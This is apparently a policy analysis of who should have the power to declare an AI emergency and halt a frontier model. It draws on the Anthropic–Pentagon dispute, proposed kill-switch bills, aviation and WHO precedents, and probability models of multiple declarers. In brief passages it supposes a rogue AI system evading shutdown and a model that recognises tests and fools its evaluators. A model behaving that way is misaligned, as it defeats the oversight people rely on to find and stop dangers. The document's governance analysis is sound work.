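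The courts also disagreed about whether to pause the government's actions while the cases continued. Lin paused them on 26 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. The Washington court refused to do so in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges from managing military AI during a war.

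On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November, so the designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

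### Buying and banning

A supply-chain designation controls what the government and its contractors buy for government work, while a hazard declaration would control what everyone can use. Hospitals and banks could keep using Claude after the designation, which did not require any official to show that Claude was about to hurt anyone. A government has much more freedom when choosing a supplier than when ordering a company to stop selling, and the Washington ruling partly depends on that difference.

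The two departments also alleged almost opposite dangers. The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse to do something, while the Commerce Department complained in June that Anthropic's newest models might do too much for the wrong people. Nothing public shows that the June order continued the Pentagon's quarrel, but because Commerce's evidence was unpublished, nobody outside the government could rule that out. Anyone who declares an emergency in good faith has a strong reason to publish the evidence, particularly when the company has recently fought with the government.

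A loosely written hazard law could let officials treat a model's refusal to follow an instruction as a hazard. Suppose the Pentagon runs a model that refuses to select human targets because its developer trained it to. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition of loss of control covers goals that an operator did not intend, so an aggressive lawyer could apply it to the refusal. Congress could prevent this by excluding from the definition any refusals that the developer disclosed in advance.

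### Pressure from industry

The strongest evidence of how a nationally important manufacturer can influence a safety decision comes from aviation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

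Two days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, Boeing's chief executive telephoned Trump to say that the planes were safe. By then China and the European Union had grounded them. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. It is unclear whether the call affected the timing, but leaving the planes in service after the first crash did far more damage. The FAA relied on Boeing for much of its technical information and was judging a product that mattered to American exports. An official judging a leading AI model would have similar reasons to hope that the next software update would fix the problem.

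AI developers can also influence a hazard law before anyone uses it. A political group called Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. A telephone call during the first hours of an emergency may leave no trace, unlike lobbying over a statute, which is fairly visible.

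The government's dependence on a developer may protect that developer better than lobbying does. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, yet expected it to keep serving his department for up to six months. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use the company's newest model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees agencies that may use the model being halted. Their losses should count against a halt, but the director should have to disclose the agencies' dependence instead of presenting it as a judgment about the danger.

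Rivals have the opposite incentive. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's partners moved an FDA contract to a competing model. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, perhaps because their own company could be designated next. When a competitor reports a danger, government testers should reproduce it before any shutdown and try the same attack on the competitor's models. If the danger is too urgent to wait for testing, officials could order a milder restriction first.

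### Which safeguards would have mattered

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each safeguard would have changed the outcome if the law had required it and officials had followed it.

| Safeguard | WHO and China | Title 42 | Hydroxychloroquine | Anthropic designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | No | No | No | No |
| Published evidence | No | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Fixed term, with no dismissal or second term | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
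| Consultation, with the advice published | No | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Inspector-general review | No | No | No | No |
| Bar on using the power over speech or contracts | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Probably |

Giving written reasons did not stop the CDC, the FDA or the Pentagon from acting. The reasons became useful later, when judges could compare them with the facts. The law that Lin applied required the Secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. A court can enforce such a specific requirement much more easily than a general duty to explain.

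Publishing the evidence, or at least showing it to the company first, would have helped most with honest mistakes. Anthropic could have told the Pentagon within a day that the company had no remote access to deployed models. That might not have changed the result, since the government switched justifications once the first one failed. In the hydroxychloroquine case, anyone could already see how weak the evidence was.

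A fixed term protects an official who wants to resist political pressure. Redfield, whom Trump could dismiss at any time, might have refused to sign the border order if his job had been safe. Hegseth was a willing participant, so job security would have made no difference. In the United States, a fixed term also offers little protection if the president can cut it short, and the Supreme Court has grown more skeptical of laws that prevent the president from doing so.

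Consultation failed in two ways. The CDC's director overrode the advice of the agency's experts, but the public did not learn this until months later. If the law had required the CDC to publish the experts' objections in March 2020, courts and Congress could have challenged the order much sooner. At the Pentagon, regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was bargaining with the company. An AI law should disqualify anyone who is negotiating with a developer from assessing its models, and should invalidate any order that breaks this rule.

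Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, usually take months to report and cannot cancel an order. Trump also dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including those at the defense and health departments. Their reviews could still reveal a pattern, such as a Secretary acting only against companies that criticize the president, but would come too late to help the first company targeted.

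Barring officials from using the power in response to a company's speech or a contract dispute would have helped Anthropic most. The Constitution already forbids retaliation for speech, but the government won in Washington by describing the dispute as being about a contract term. A hazard law should therefore state that neither a company's public statements nor its refusal to accept a contract term can count as evidence of danger. But a developer could pick a public fight with the government and then call every order retaliation. To prevent this, an order should stand if the remaining evidence justifies it and a second official who has no part in the dispute confirms that within a day.

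A public log of contacts might help when an official quietly withholds a declaration, a problem the other safeguards do little to address. The official would record every contact from the developer, its rivals, the White House or another agency about a reported danger, and publish the list within a week of issuing or refusing an order. Pence's reported call to Redfield would have appeared on such a list. Some people would avoid the log by using intermediaries, and officials might have to delay publishing entries that reveal intelligence sources. But if an official refused to issue an order after four calls from the developer's chief executive, people would at least ask why while the model was still running.

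## Comparing the institutions that could decide

Political pressure falls on whoever can declare an emergency, so the choice of declarer matters a lot. The bills and the debate around them suggest eight candidates: the developer, a security department, a commerce department, a technical testing institute, a new independent agency, a state government, a court and the head of government. Five tests help to compare them:

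- Evidence: can it get the logs, test results and the model itself without asking permission?
- Skill: can its own staff tell what that evidence means?
- Speed: can it act within hours, including at night or on a weekend?
- Independence: can it displease the government or the industry and keep its job?
- Accountability: can voters, or people they elect, remove or overrule whoever gets it wrong?

Protecting decision-makers from pressure also makes them harder to hold accountable. A judge with life tenure is hard to pressure, but voters can't remove that judge after a bad decision. They can remove a president, which gives the president a reason to consider their reaction to every decision.

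### The developer

In April 2026 Anthropic showed how well a developer can do this job. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so it withheld general release and gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their own software. The people deciding had direct access to the model and didn't have to wait for a hearing, while no American official had clear authority to restrict its release.

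Most outsiders could not test the model to check Anthropic's reasons, because only the selected organizations had access to it. A company can also benefit from announcing that its product is too powerful to sell, so a skeptic in April could not easily tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or marketing the model.

Developers can also choose not to hold a model back. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause its latest models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic may have been right to refuse, but it made the decision itself in both April and June. A less careful competitor could have released a model similar to Mythos Preview in April.

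The July break-in at Hugging Face weakened the case for relying on developers' cooperation, as the White House had done in its voluntary testing scheme. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said in August that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for well-defined government response capabilities before the next major incident. A developer should still have a duty to stop its own dangerous model, because nobody else can do it as quickly, but someone else needs the power to stop the model if the developer doesn't.

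### A security department

A bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Two groups that advocate safety guardrails, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026). Moran argues that AI should keep advancing but humans must keep the ability to control it.

Security agencies work around the clock and can handle secret evidence, such as an intercepted message about a plan to misuse a model. The bill would also let the Secretary subpoena documents. Technical skill is more scattered across agencies. LawAI notes that the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of a voluntary program to test models' hacking abilities, but that agency is part of the Defense Department. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that would handle AI orders, lost about a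 third of its staff in 2025.

Security officials also tend to know more about hacking than about biology or what happens when a hospital loses its software. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The June order, which Commerce justified on national security grounds, is a fair example. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, the order was meant to stop attackers but hurt people who defend computer systems. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. A security department may also be a customer of the company it is judging, as the Pentagon was.

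### A commerce department

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give this authority to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department already contains the government's main AI testing center. The Secretary, a politician, would have to consult an expert, the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would not need that official's agreement.

The expert Under Secretary would be in a weak position. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) notes that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the office. Private evaluators would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but that duty would cover only about five companies, and the Secretary would not have to act.

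The Canary Institute also objects that the bill grants no investigative powers, such as subpoenas. This objection is mostly right, but the Under Secretary could require the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment after a serious incident and demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. These powers would help more with a later order than with the first one.

Commerce acted quickly in June but did poorly on almost everything else. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, was reportedly the partner that flagged the jailbreak, and Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government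 now has a kill switch it can use whenever anyone reports a flaw.

A commerce department also exists to help businesses succeed. Congress has separated promotion from safety before. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida, it removed the promotion of aviation from the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Commerce could still hold the authority to declare an emergency, but its Secretary would often have to decide whether to halt a product that the rest of the department was trying to export.

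### What the 737 MAX showed

A regulator can remain close to an industry even when it no longer has a duty to promote it. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the planes on 11 March and the European Union did so on 12 March. Also on 12 March, the FAA said it had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for grounding them. It grounded them on 13 March, and President Trump announced the decision himself.

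Each regulator knew that two nearly new planes had crashed within minutes of takeoff, less than five months apart. China and the EU stopped flights because the crashes were similar, while the FAA waited for data linking them. The FAA had the most technical knowledge of the plane and acted last. It also had the closest ties to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

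The other regulators were more distant from Boeing but not neutral. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and Europe is home to Airbus. But Chinese airlines had about 96 of the planes, more than American airlines had, so grounding them was expensive for China. The two-day difference led to no deaths, unlike the months that passed after the first crash. Still, it suggests that the best-informed regulator can be the slowest to act if it has worked closely with the manufacturer and has already approved the product.

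Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites the FAA as an example for AI regulation and wants models to pass technical inspections before release, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The comparison makes sense for inspections but less so for emergencies, because an agency that has certified a model would have to admit that it may have missed something before it could halt the model.

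### A testing institute or a new agency

The argument for giving this authority to a government testing institute is that it has the strongest technical skill of any public body. In Germany, however, LawAI describes growing agreement that a national AI safety institute should have a purely scientific and technical mandate, informing the federal government's decisions rather than making them. Interest groups there want the institute to be clearly distinct from regulators.

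Separating testing from the power to halt models makes developers more willing to share them with the testing institute, and scientists who only measure have less reason to adjust a result to suit a decision. But a tester who finds something alarming at midnight would have to find an official willing to act. If the law guarantees access to models, the institute no longer depends on developers' goodwill, and the argument against letting it halt a model at least briefly is much weaker.

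Others want a new body. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new federal agency as part of a five-step plan, Semafor reports. Senator Sanders's bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The president can dismiss the head of a Cabinet department, so it would not be independent, but it would have no other industry to promote and could build expertise in AI.

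A new agency would take years to build and would have to recruit from the companies it judged. Congress may also be unable to protect the agency's leaders from removal. According to the Canary Institute, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials, so establishing the agency in statute is almost the only lasting protection Congress can offer.

It is still worth establishing the deciding body by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, existed only under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attack on telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created by statute, has survived for about 60 years. It has kept its independence partly because it investigates and recommends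 but can't ground a plane, whereas an agency that could shut down a frontier model would make more enemies.

### States, courts and presidents

California wants the authority to declare an AI system an emergency hazard. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, which makes inspections easier, and the state already receives their incident reports. A governor also doesn't answer to the president, which would have helped a company in Anthropic's position this year. But California collects a lot of tax from AI companies and has few specialists of its own.

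A California order could also stop a model for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Such an order could still be lawful. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised almost all of those pigs in other states. But pork producers could keep separate supplies for California, while a state order to shut down a model or stop its training would leave no model to offer in other states.

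Courts are the most independent of these institutions. Anthropic's October draft would rely on them, but its more flexible June framework included an option for an agency to impose a temporary remedy in an imminent emergency, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Courts are better suited to this kind of review than to making the initial decision. A judge can't open a case, has no staff monitoring models, and learns about the danger only from the parties, but is well placed to decide whether someone else had good grounds to act.

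A court may have to be involved if the developer can't or won't stop its system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly, and that going to court is the realistic route. Cutting grid power might not stop the system anyway, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The paper also criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Whoever declares the emergency will need staff who can find the right building and know whom to call there.

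None of the main federal bills gives the president the power to declare an AI emergency, but presidents can act faster than anyone and command every agency. They are also the most clearly accountable to voters. According to a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults want AI development paused, and an unelected official may easily overlook that. But a president's decision could be biased, because the president also deals with a developer as a customer, a critic and sometimes a political opponent. Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

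The current administration has offered little protection of that kind. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration's AI framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered. It would be better for the president to be told of a hazard early than to judge the model personally. The emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues propose would alert national security advisors and coordinate departments, so the president could direct a government-wide response without making that judgment.

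### Which weaknesses a law can fix

These ratings are rough judgments of American institutions as they are now, or as a proposed law would set them up.

| Candidate | Evidence | Skill | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good | Good | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Security department | Fair | Fair | Good | Weak | Fair |
| Commerce department | Fair | Fair | Good | Weak | Fair |
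| Testing institute | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| New independent agency | Fair | Weak at first | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| State government | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair, but only to its own voters |
| Court | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good | Weak |
| Head of government | Fair | Weak | Good | Weak | Good |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, partly because some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others. Congress can give any public body access to logs and models with one sentence of legislation. Building expertise takes longer because the body has to hire or borrow staff. A law can do much less to secure independence, especially if the president can dismiss the official, and it can't make a developer answerable to voters.

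The tests also matter at different times. Evidence, skill and speed matter most in the first two days, when somebody has to recognize the danger and stop it. Independence and accountability matter more once an order has lasted for weeks and the company is losing customers. Among public bodies, the testing institute is the best candidate for the first two days, because skill takes the longest to build, but a poor one for the later period. So it makes sense to consider giving the power to more than one body.

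### One declarer or several

Suppose that three bodies each catch a real danger 70% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

If any one of them can act, a real danger escapes only when all three miss it:

- real dangers caught: 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%
- false alarms: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

If two of the three must agree, either exactly two or all three have to see a danger:

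- real dangers caught: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%
- false alarms: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three must agree:

- real dangers caught: 0.7³ = 34.3%
- false alarms: 0.1³ = 0.1%

A majority rule produces fewer false alarms than a single declarer and misses fewer real dangers. Unanimity nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about two thirds of real dangers, which is a serious drawback of requiring several departments to approve every order.

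The percentages hide how many more safe models than dangerous ones would come under suspicion. Suppose officials receive 1,000 serious reports and 50 of them concern a real danger:

| Rule | Real dangers caught, of 50 | Safe models halted, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 35 | 95 |
| Any one of three | 49 | 257 |
| Two of three | 39 | 27 |
| All three | 17 | 1 |

Letting any one body order a halt causes about 24 more false alarms than a majority rule does for each extra danger it catches. If a halt costs $300 million, those false alarms cost about $7 billion. That is worth paying to catch the $20 billion harm from the earlier example, half of which a halt would prevent, but not a $1 billion harm. If each halt lasts only two days, at $15 million a day, the 24 false alarms cost about $700 million. So it is reasonable to let any one of several bodies order a short pause, but a long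 shutdown should need wider agreement.

### When three bodies are really one

The 97.3% detection rate depends on the big assumption that the three bodies judge independently. Suppose they all rely on the developer's incident report, and the report leaves out the warning sign in a quarter of real cases. Each body could still catch 70% of dangers, but together they could never catch more than 75%, however carefully they read. If all three always reach the same conclusion from the report, they catch 70% of dangers and raise false alarms 10% of the time under every rule, just as one body would.

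Institutions that rely on the same evidence can also raise the same false alarm. If Commerce, the National Security Agency and the White House had all watched the same jailbreak demonstration in June, their agreement would have been little stronger as evidence than the judgment of any one of them. Similarly, a model that recognizes when it is being tested may fool every institute that uses similar tests.

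Institutions can influence each other's decisions. Once China and Europe had grounded the 737 MAX, any regulator that left it flying was taking a much more visible risk. Some of the later groundings were probably responses to the earlier ones, so fewer countries had independently concluded that the plane was dangerous than had grounded it.

A law can make the bodies more independent by giving them different evidence. One could place an inspector inside the company, another could run its own tests, and a third could take reports from employees and victims. Each should record its view before seeing the others'. These measures are more useful than adding a fourth body when all of them would read the same report.

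### Splitting the power

In the most promising arrangement, a technical body can impose a short pause, which an accountable official must then confirm, change or lift. The head of a testing institute could order a 48-hour pause. Within that time, the Secretary would have to issue a longer emergency order or end the pause, giving reasons either way. The government would still have to go to court within 72 hours of the start of the pause.

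The pause gives the official better evidence as well as time. Suppose any one of three technical bodies can start it, with the same error rates as before. Suppose also that after two days of investigation the official confirms 90% of the pauses on dangerous models and 20% of those on safe ones:

- dangerous models under a longer order: 0.973 × 0.9 = 87.6%
- safe models under a longer order: 0.271 × 0.2 = 5.4%

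This arrangement catches more real dangers than the majority rule but also raises more false alarms, most of which last only two days. The figures for the official are invented, and the official would do worse if the developer withheld its logs. A pause should therefore require the developer to hand them over.

If the official does nothing, the pause should lapse. Otherwise a body with no political accountability could keep a model off indefinitely without the official ever making a decision. The law should treat silence as a refusal and require that refusal to be published under the official's name, so that people with a right to petition can challenge it.

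The FRONTIER Act could include such a split without much redrafting, because it already distinguishes provisional orders from final ones. Congress could let the Under Secretary issue a short provisional order and leave the final order to the Secretary. Congress would also need to give the Under Secretary a fixed term and a budget. Otherwise, the Secretary could prevent an unwelcome pause by appointing someone who would never order one.

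Review by the Secretary also helps with a constitutional problem. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a superior could review their decisions. Letting the Secretary lift a technical official's pause at any time should satisfy that rule.

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates why a plane crashed, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether similar planes can fly. Separating investigation from orders in the same way for AI would stop the official who issued an emergency order from controlling the inquiry into whether it was justified. This would do little in the first hours, because investigations take time, but the findings would help when the order came up for renewal.

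### Blame, forum shopping and federal conflict

Sharing a power can make everyone less careful. Suppose each of the three bodies expects the others to do the work, and each one's chance of catching a danger falls from 70% to 50%. A majority rule then catches 50% of dangers, while one attentive body would catch 70%. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. But CISA, the FBI and perhaps the Pentagon would still respond to a rogue system, and the Canary Institute notes that the bill doesn't explain how they would coordinate. The law should name one duty officer who receives every report and must make sure that somebody decides.

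Letting several bodies declare an emergency also encourages forum shopping, which means choosing whichever decision-maker seems friendliest. A company that wants a competitor's model stopped could take the same complaint to three bodies and get three chances at a false alarm. The three bodies could also impose one pause after another on the same facts, turning 48 hours into six days. To prevent this, the duty officer could send each report to all three at once, and the law could allow only one pause unless new evidence appears. Developers will also forum-shop, by building close relations with the department they most want to judge them. Requiring the bodies to log their contacts with developers would at least make this easier to see.

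The hardest conflicts would be between the federal government and the states. California might order a shutdown while the Commerce Department considered the model safe, or while a federal agency was using it. A state generally can't regulate the federal government's operations, so the model might have to keep running for federal users alone, which some developers may be unable to arrange. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't clearly resolve this, because the summary from Trahan's office doesn't list emergency shutdowns among the powers that states would lose. Courts might still find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme, and they would have to decide during the emergency.

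Congress could pass a law in advance that lets a state order a pause of up to 72 hours, after which the federal official would decide. California could then respond quickly to a danger in its own laboratories, but no single state could keep a model from the whole country for long. A president who favored the developer could end the state's pause too easily, so the state should be able to challenge that decision in federal court and keep the pause in force for a few more days while a judge considers it.

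## Declarations that cross borders

National governments can disagree about a model, as California and Washington can, but no legislature has the authority to settle their dispute. Developers typically train a frontier model in one country, run it in data centers in several and sell it in most of the world. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June, users everywhere lost the model and other governments had no say. By contrast, Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT covered only people in Italy, and the service kept running elsewhere.

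How much a halt achieves therefore depends on which government orders it. Suppose criminals are using a closed model to attack hospital computers around the world, and a country with 2% of the model's users blocks it. At best, the block stops the attackers there, and the country's hospitals remain exposed to all the others. The government of the developer's home country could stop nearly all the attacks with one order. Other governments need to persuade that government to act, or at least hear about the danger early enough to protect themselves. An international alarm could help with both, and WHO has the longest record of sounding one.

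### What governments did with WHO's advice

When WHO declared Ebola an emergency in August 2014, it advised against any general ban on travel or trade. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later found that 58 countries, about 30%, had travel rules that exceeded or disregarded this advice. A panel that reviewed WHO's response put the share at nearly a quarter of its member states. In September the UN Security Council urged governments to lift their restrictions, in a resolution with 130 sponsors. Australia voted for it, and the next month stopped processing visas for people from the three worst-hit countries. Canada did much the same within days, although it had protested in 2003 when WHO advised travelers to avoid Toronto because of SARS.

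WHO again advised against travel restrictions when it declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. Four weeks later, 38 countries had reported measures to WHO that significantly interfered with travel, and by 20 April every destination tracked by the UN's tourism agency had some restriction. The IHR allow a government to go beyond WHO's advice but require it to send WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, with no penalty if it sends nothing.

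Some of these governments may have been right to ignore the advice. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* that China's closure of Wuhan cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February 2020, so restricting travel can give other countries more time to respond. The compliance figures do not separate careful governments that wanted a few extra weeks from governments that panicked.

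Governments would probably treat an international declaration of an AI emergency the same way. They would notice it and then do what they preferred, which might be to block the model, ban every AI product from its country of origin, or do nothing.

### The penalty for reporting

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. The next day Britain announced a ban on most travelers from South Africa and five of its neighbors, and the United States and many other countries soon followed. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing the virus and detecting variants quickly. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was in Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa, which had looked hardest for the variant, still suffered most from the bans.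 Britain lifted its ban after three weeks, when Omicron was already spreading there.

A government deciding whether to report can expect some help, worth A, and a penalty, P. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability q that someone else finds out, which would cost it K in penalties and lost trust. Reporting is the better choice when:

A + q × K > P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the help is worth $0.1 billion, the penalty for reporting is $0.5 billion and the cost of being caught is $1 billion. The government should then report only if the chance of discovery is above 40%.

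The incentive to report would probably be weaker for AI. Other countries have no vaccine to send, so A may be close to zero, and the evidence is in the developer's private logs, so q may be 10% or less. Under those assumptions, a government would report only if it expected to lose less than $0.1 billion by reporting.

Governments could raise the chance of discovery through independent testing and whistleblower protection. A country that reports could receive technical help, and other countries could promise not to restrict its unrelated models because of the report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points to a related rule in the EU's code of practice, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That rule removes a legal reason for companies to stay silent, but a company that reports may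 still lose customers.

### A WHO for AI

An AI body modeled on WHO would be further from the evidence than WHO is, because its member governments would themselves depend on developers for information. Each extra step in reporting gives someone another chance to delay or soften the news.

An AI body would also depend heavily on one or two members. President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, blaming its handling of COVID-19 and its closeness to other governments, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest government donor but could still declare an Ebola emergency in May 2026, because the patients were in Congo and Uganda and both governments cooperated. An AI body would find it harder to act without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. If it declared an American model a hazard and the United States left in protest,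 it would lose the member whose cooperation it needed most.

The United Nations' expert body on AI is not built for emergencies. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to two, with the United States opposed. The panel's main job is to produce an annual report. Bengio and colleagues produce a separate scientific assessment, advised by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China but not the United States. That assessment makes no policy recommendations.

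Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that the UN panel could audit crisis prevention after the fact. This role suits a panel that works slowly and represents many countries. For the emergency itself, Chatham House prefers rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, hosted by the international network of government AI institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. But China was not among the network's ten members when it began in 2024. The network's teams could help Japan respond within a day to a failure in an American model, but they would have no obvious way to get access to a Chinese laboratory.

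### Two alarms in two days

A regional body can sometimes act when a global one can't. On 13 August 2024 Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, declared mpox a continental emergency, the first time the agency had used this power. WHO declared its own emergency the next day.

Tedros had announced a week before the African declaration that he would convene a committee, so the declaration did not force WHO to act. But it put an African institution in charge of saying what Africa needed. Kaseya said the continent needed about 10 million vaccine doses and had roughly 200,000. Fear of offending the affected countries had slowed WHO in 2014, and a body that those countries had set up themselves had less reason to fear offending them.

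The overlap also caused some confusion. Africa CDC reported 517 deaths that year across the continent, but a day later WHO reported 537 in Congo alone. In September the two agencies agreed on a joint response plan with a single budget. It would have helped to prepare this plan beforehand. A year later WHO ended its emergency but Africa CDC kept its own in force, so officials in Congo got conflicting answers about whether the emergency was over. Because both agencies relied mostly on Congo's data, the second declaration added little evidence to the first.

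Conflicting declarations do little harm unless one of them orders someone to stop something. The European Union, for example, might order a company to withdraw an AI model that American officials had just cleared, and the company would then have to separate its users by region. Regional authorities should at least agree in advance to tell each other before they issue or lift an order, and to publish the same basic facts about the incident.

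### Agreements written in advance

Chatham House recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm conditions and adopt them once an emergency creates the political will, rather than negotiate from scratch during a crisis. The draft should fix the main obligations and the method of enforcement, but include optional modules that negotiators can choose from to suit the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

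Governments agreed faster on reporting nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to notify others of any accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. Negotiators moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines the year before on what to report. An AI treaty could be just as short, specifying which events count, whom to tell and by when.

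Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's voluntary guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The EU's code sorts them by type of harm, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so classifications under one system don't convert neatly into the other.

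A shared scale would help governments compare reports, but they should not wait for a rating before sending one. On the nuclear industry's scale of 0 to 7, Japan rated the Fukushima accident 4 on the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 six days later, and to 7 a month after the disaster began. A government that waited for a confident rating would have warned its neighbors too late. For AI, a short list of events that developers must always report could also trigger the notice to other governments, and the rating can follow.

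Chatham House also wants governments to agree on "red lines" that would activate these arrangements automatically. It doubts that large multilateral forums could respond to a crisis themselves, because they work by long deliberation and consensus. But they can agree beforehand on vocabulary for officials to use in quick private conversations.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important of those conversations would be between the United States and China, which began to arrange for it in 2026. They agreed on new AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first round in September during their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, both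 sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", and neither announcement defines an incident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

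Beijing seems to want a more detailed arrangement than a telephone hotline. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says China and the United States must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. These are the right questions, but the last probably can't be answered, because neither government would accept a penalty that the other imposed.

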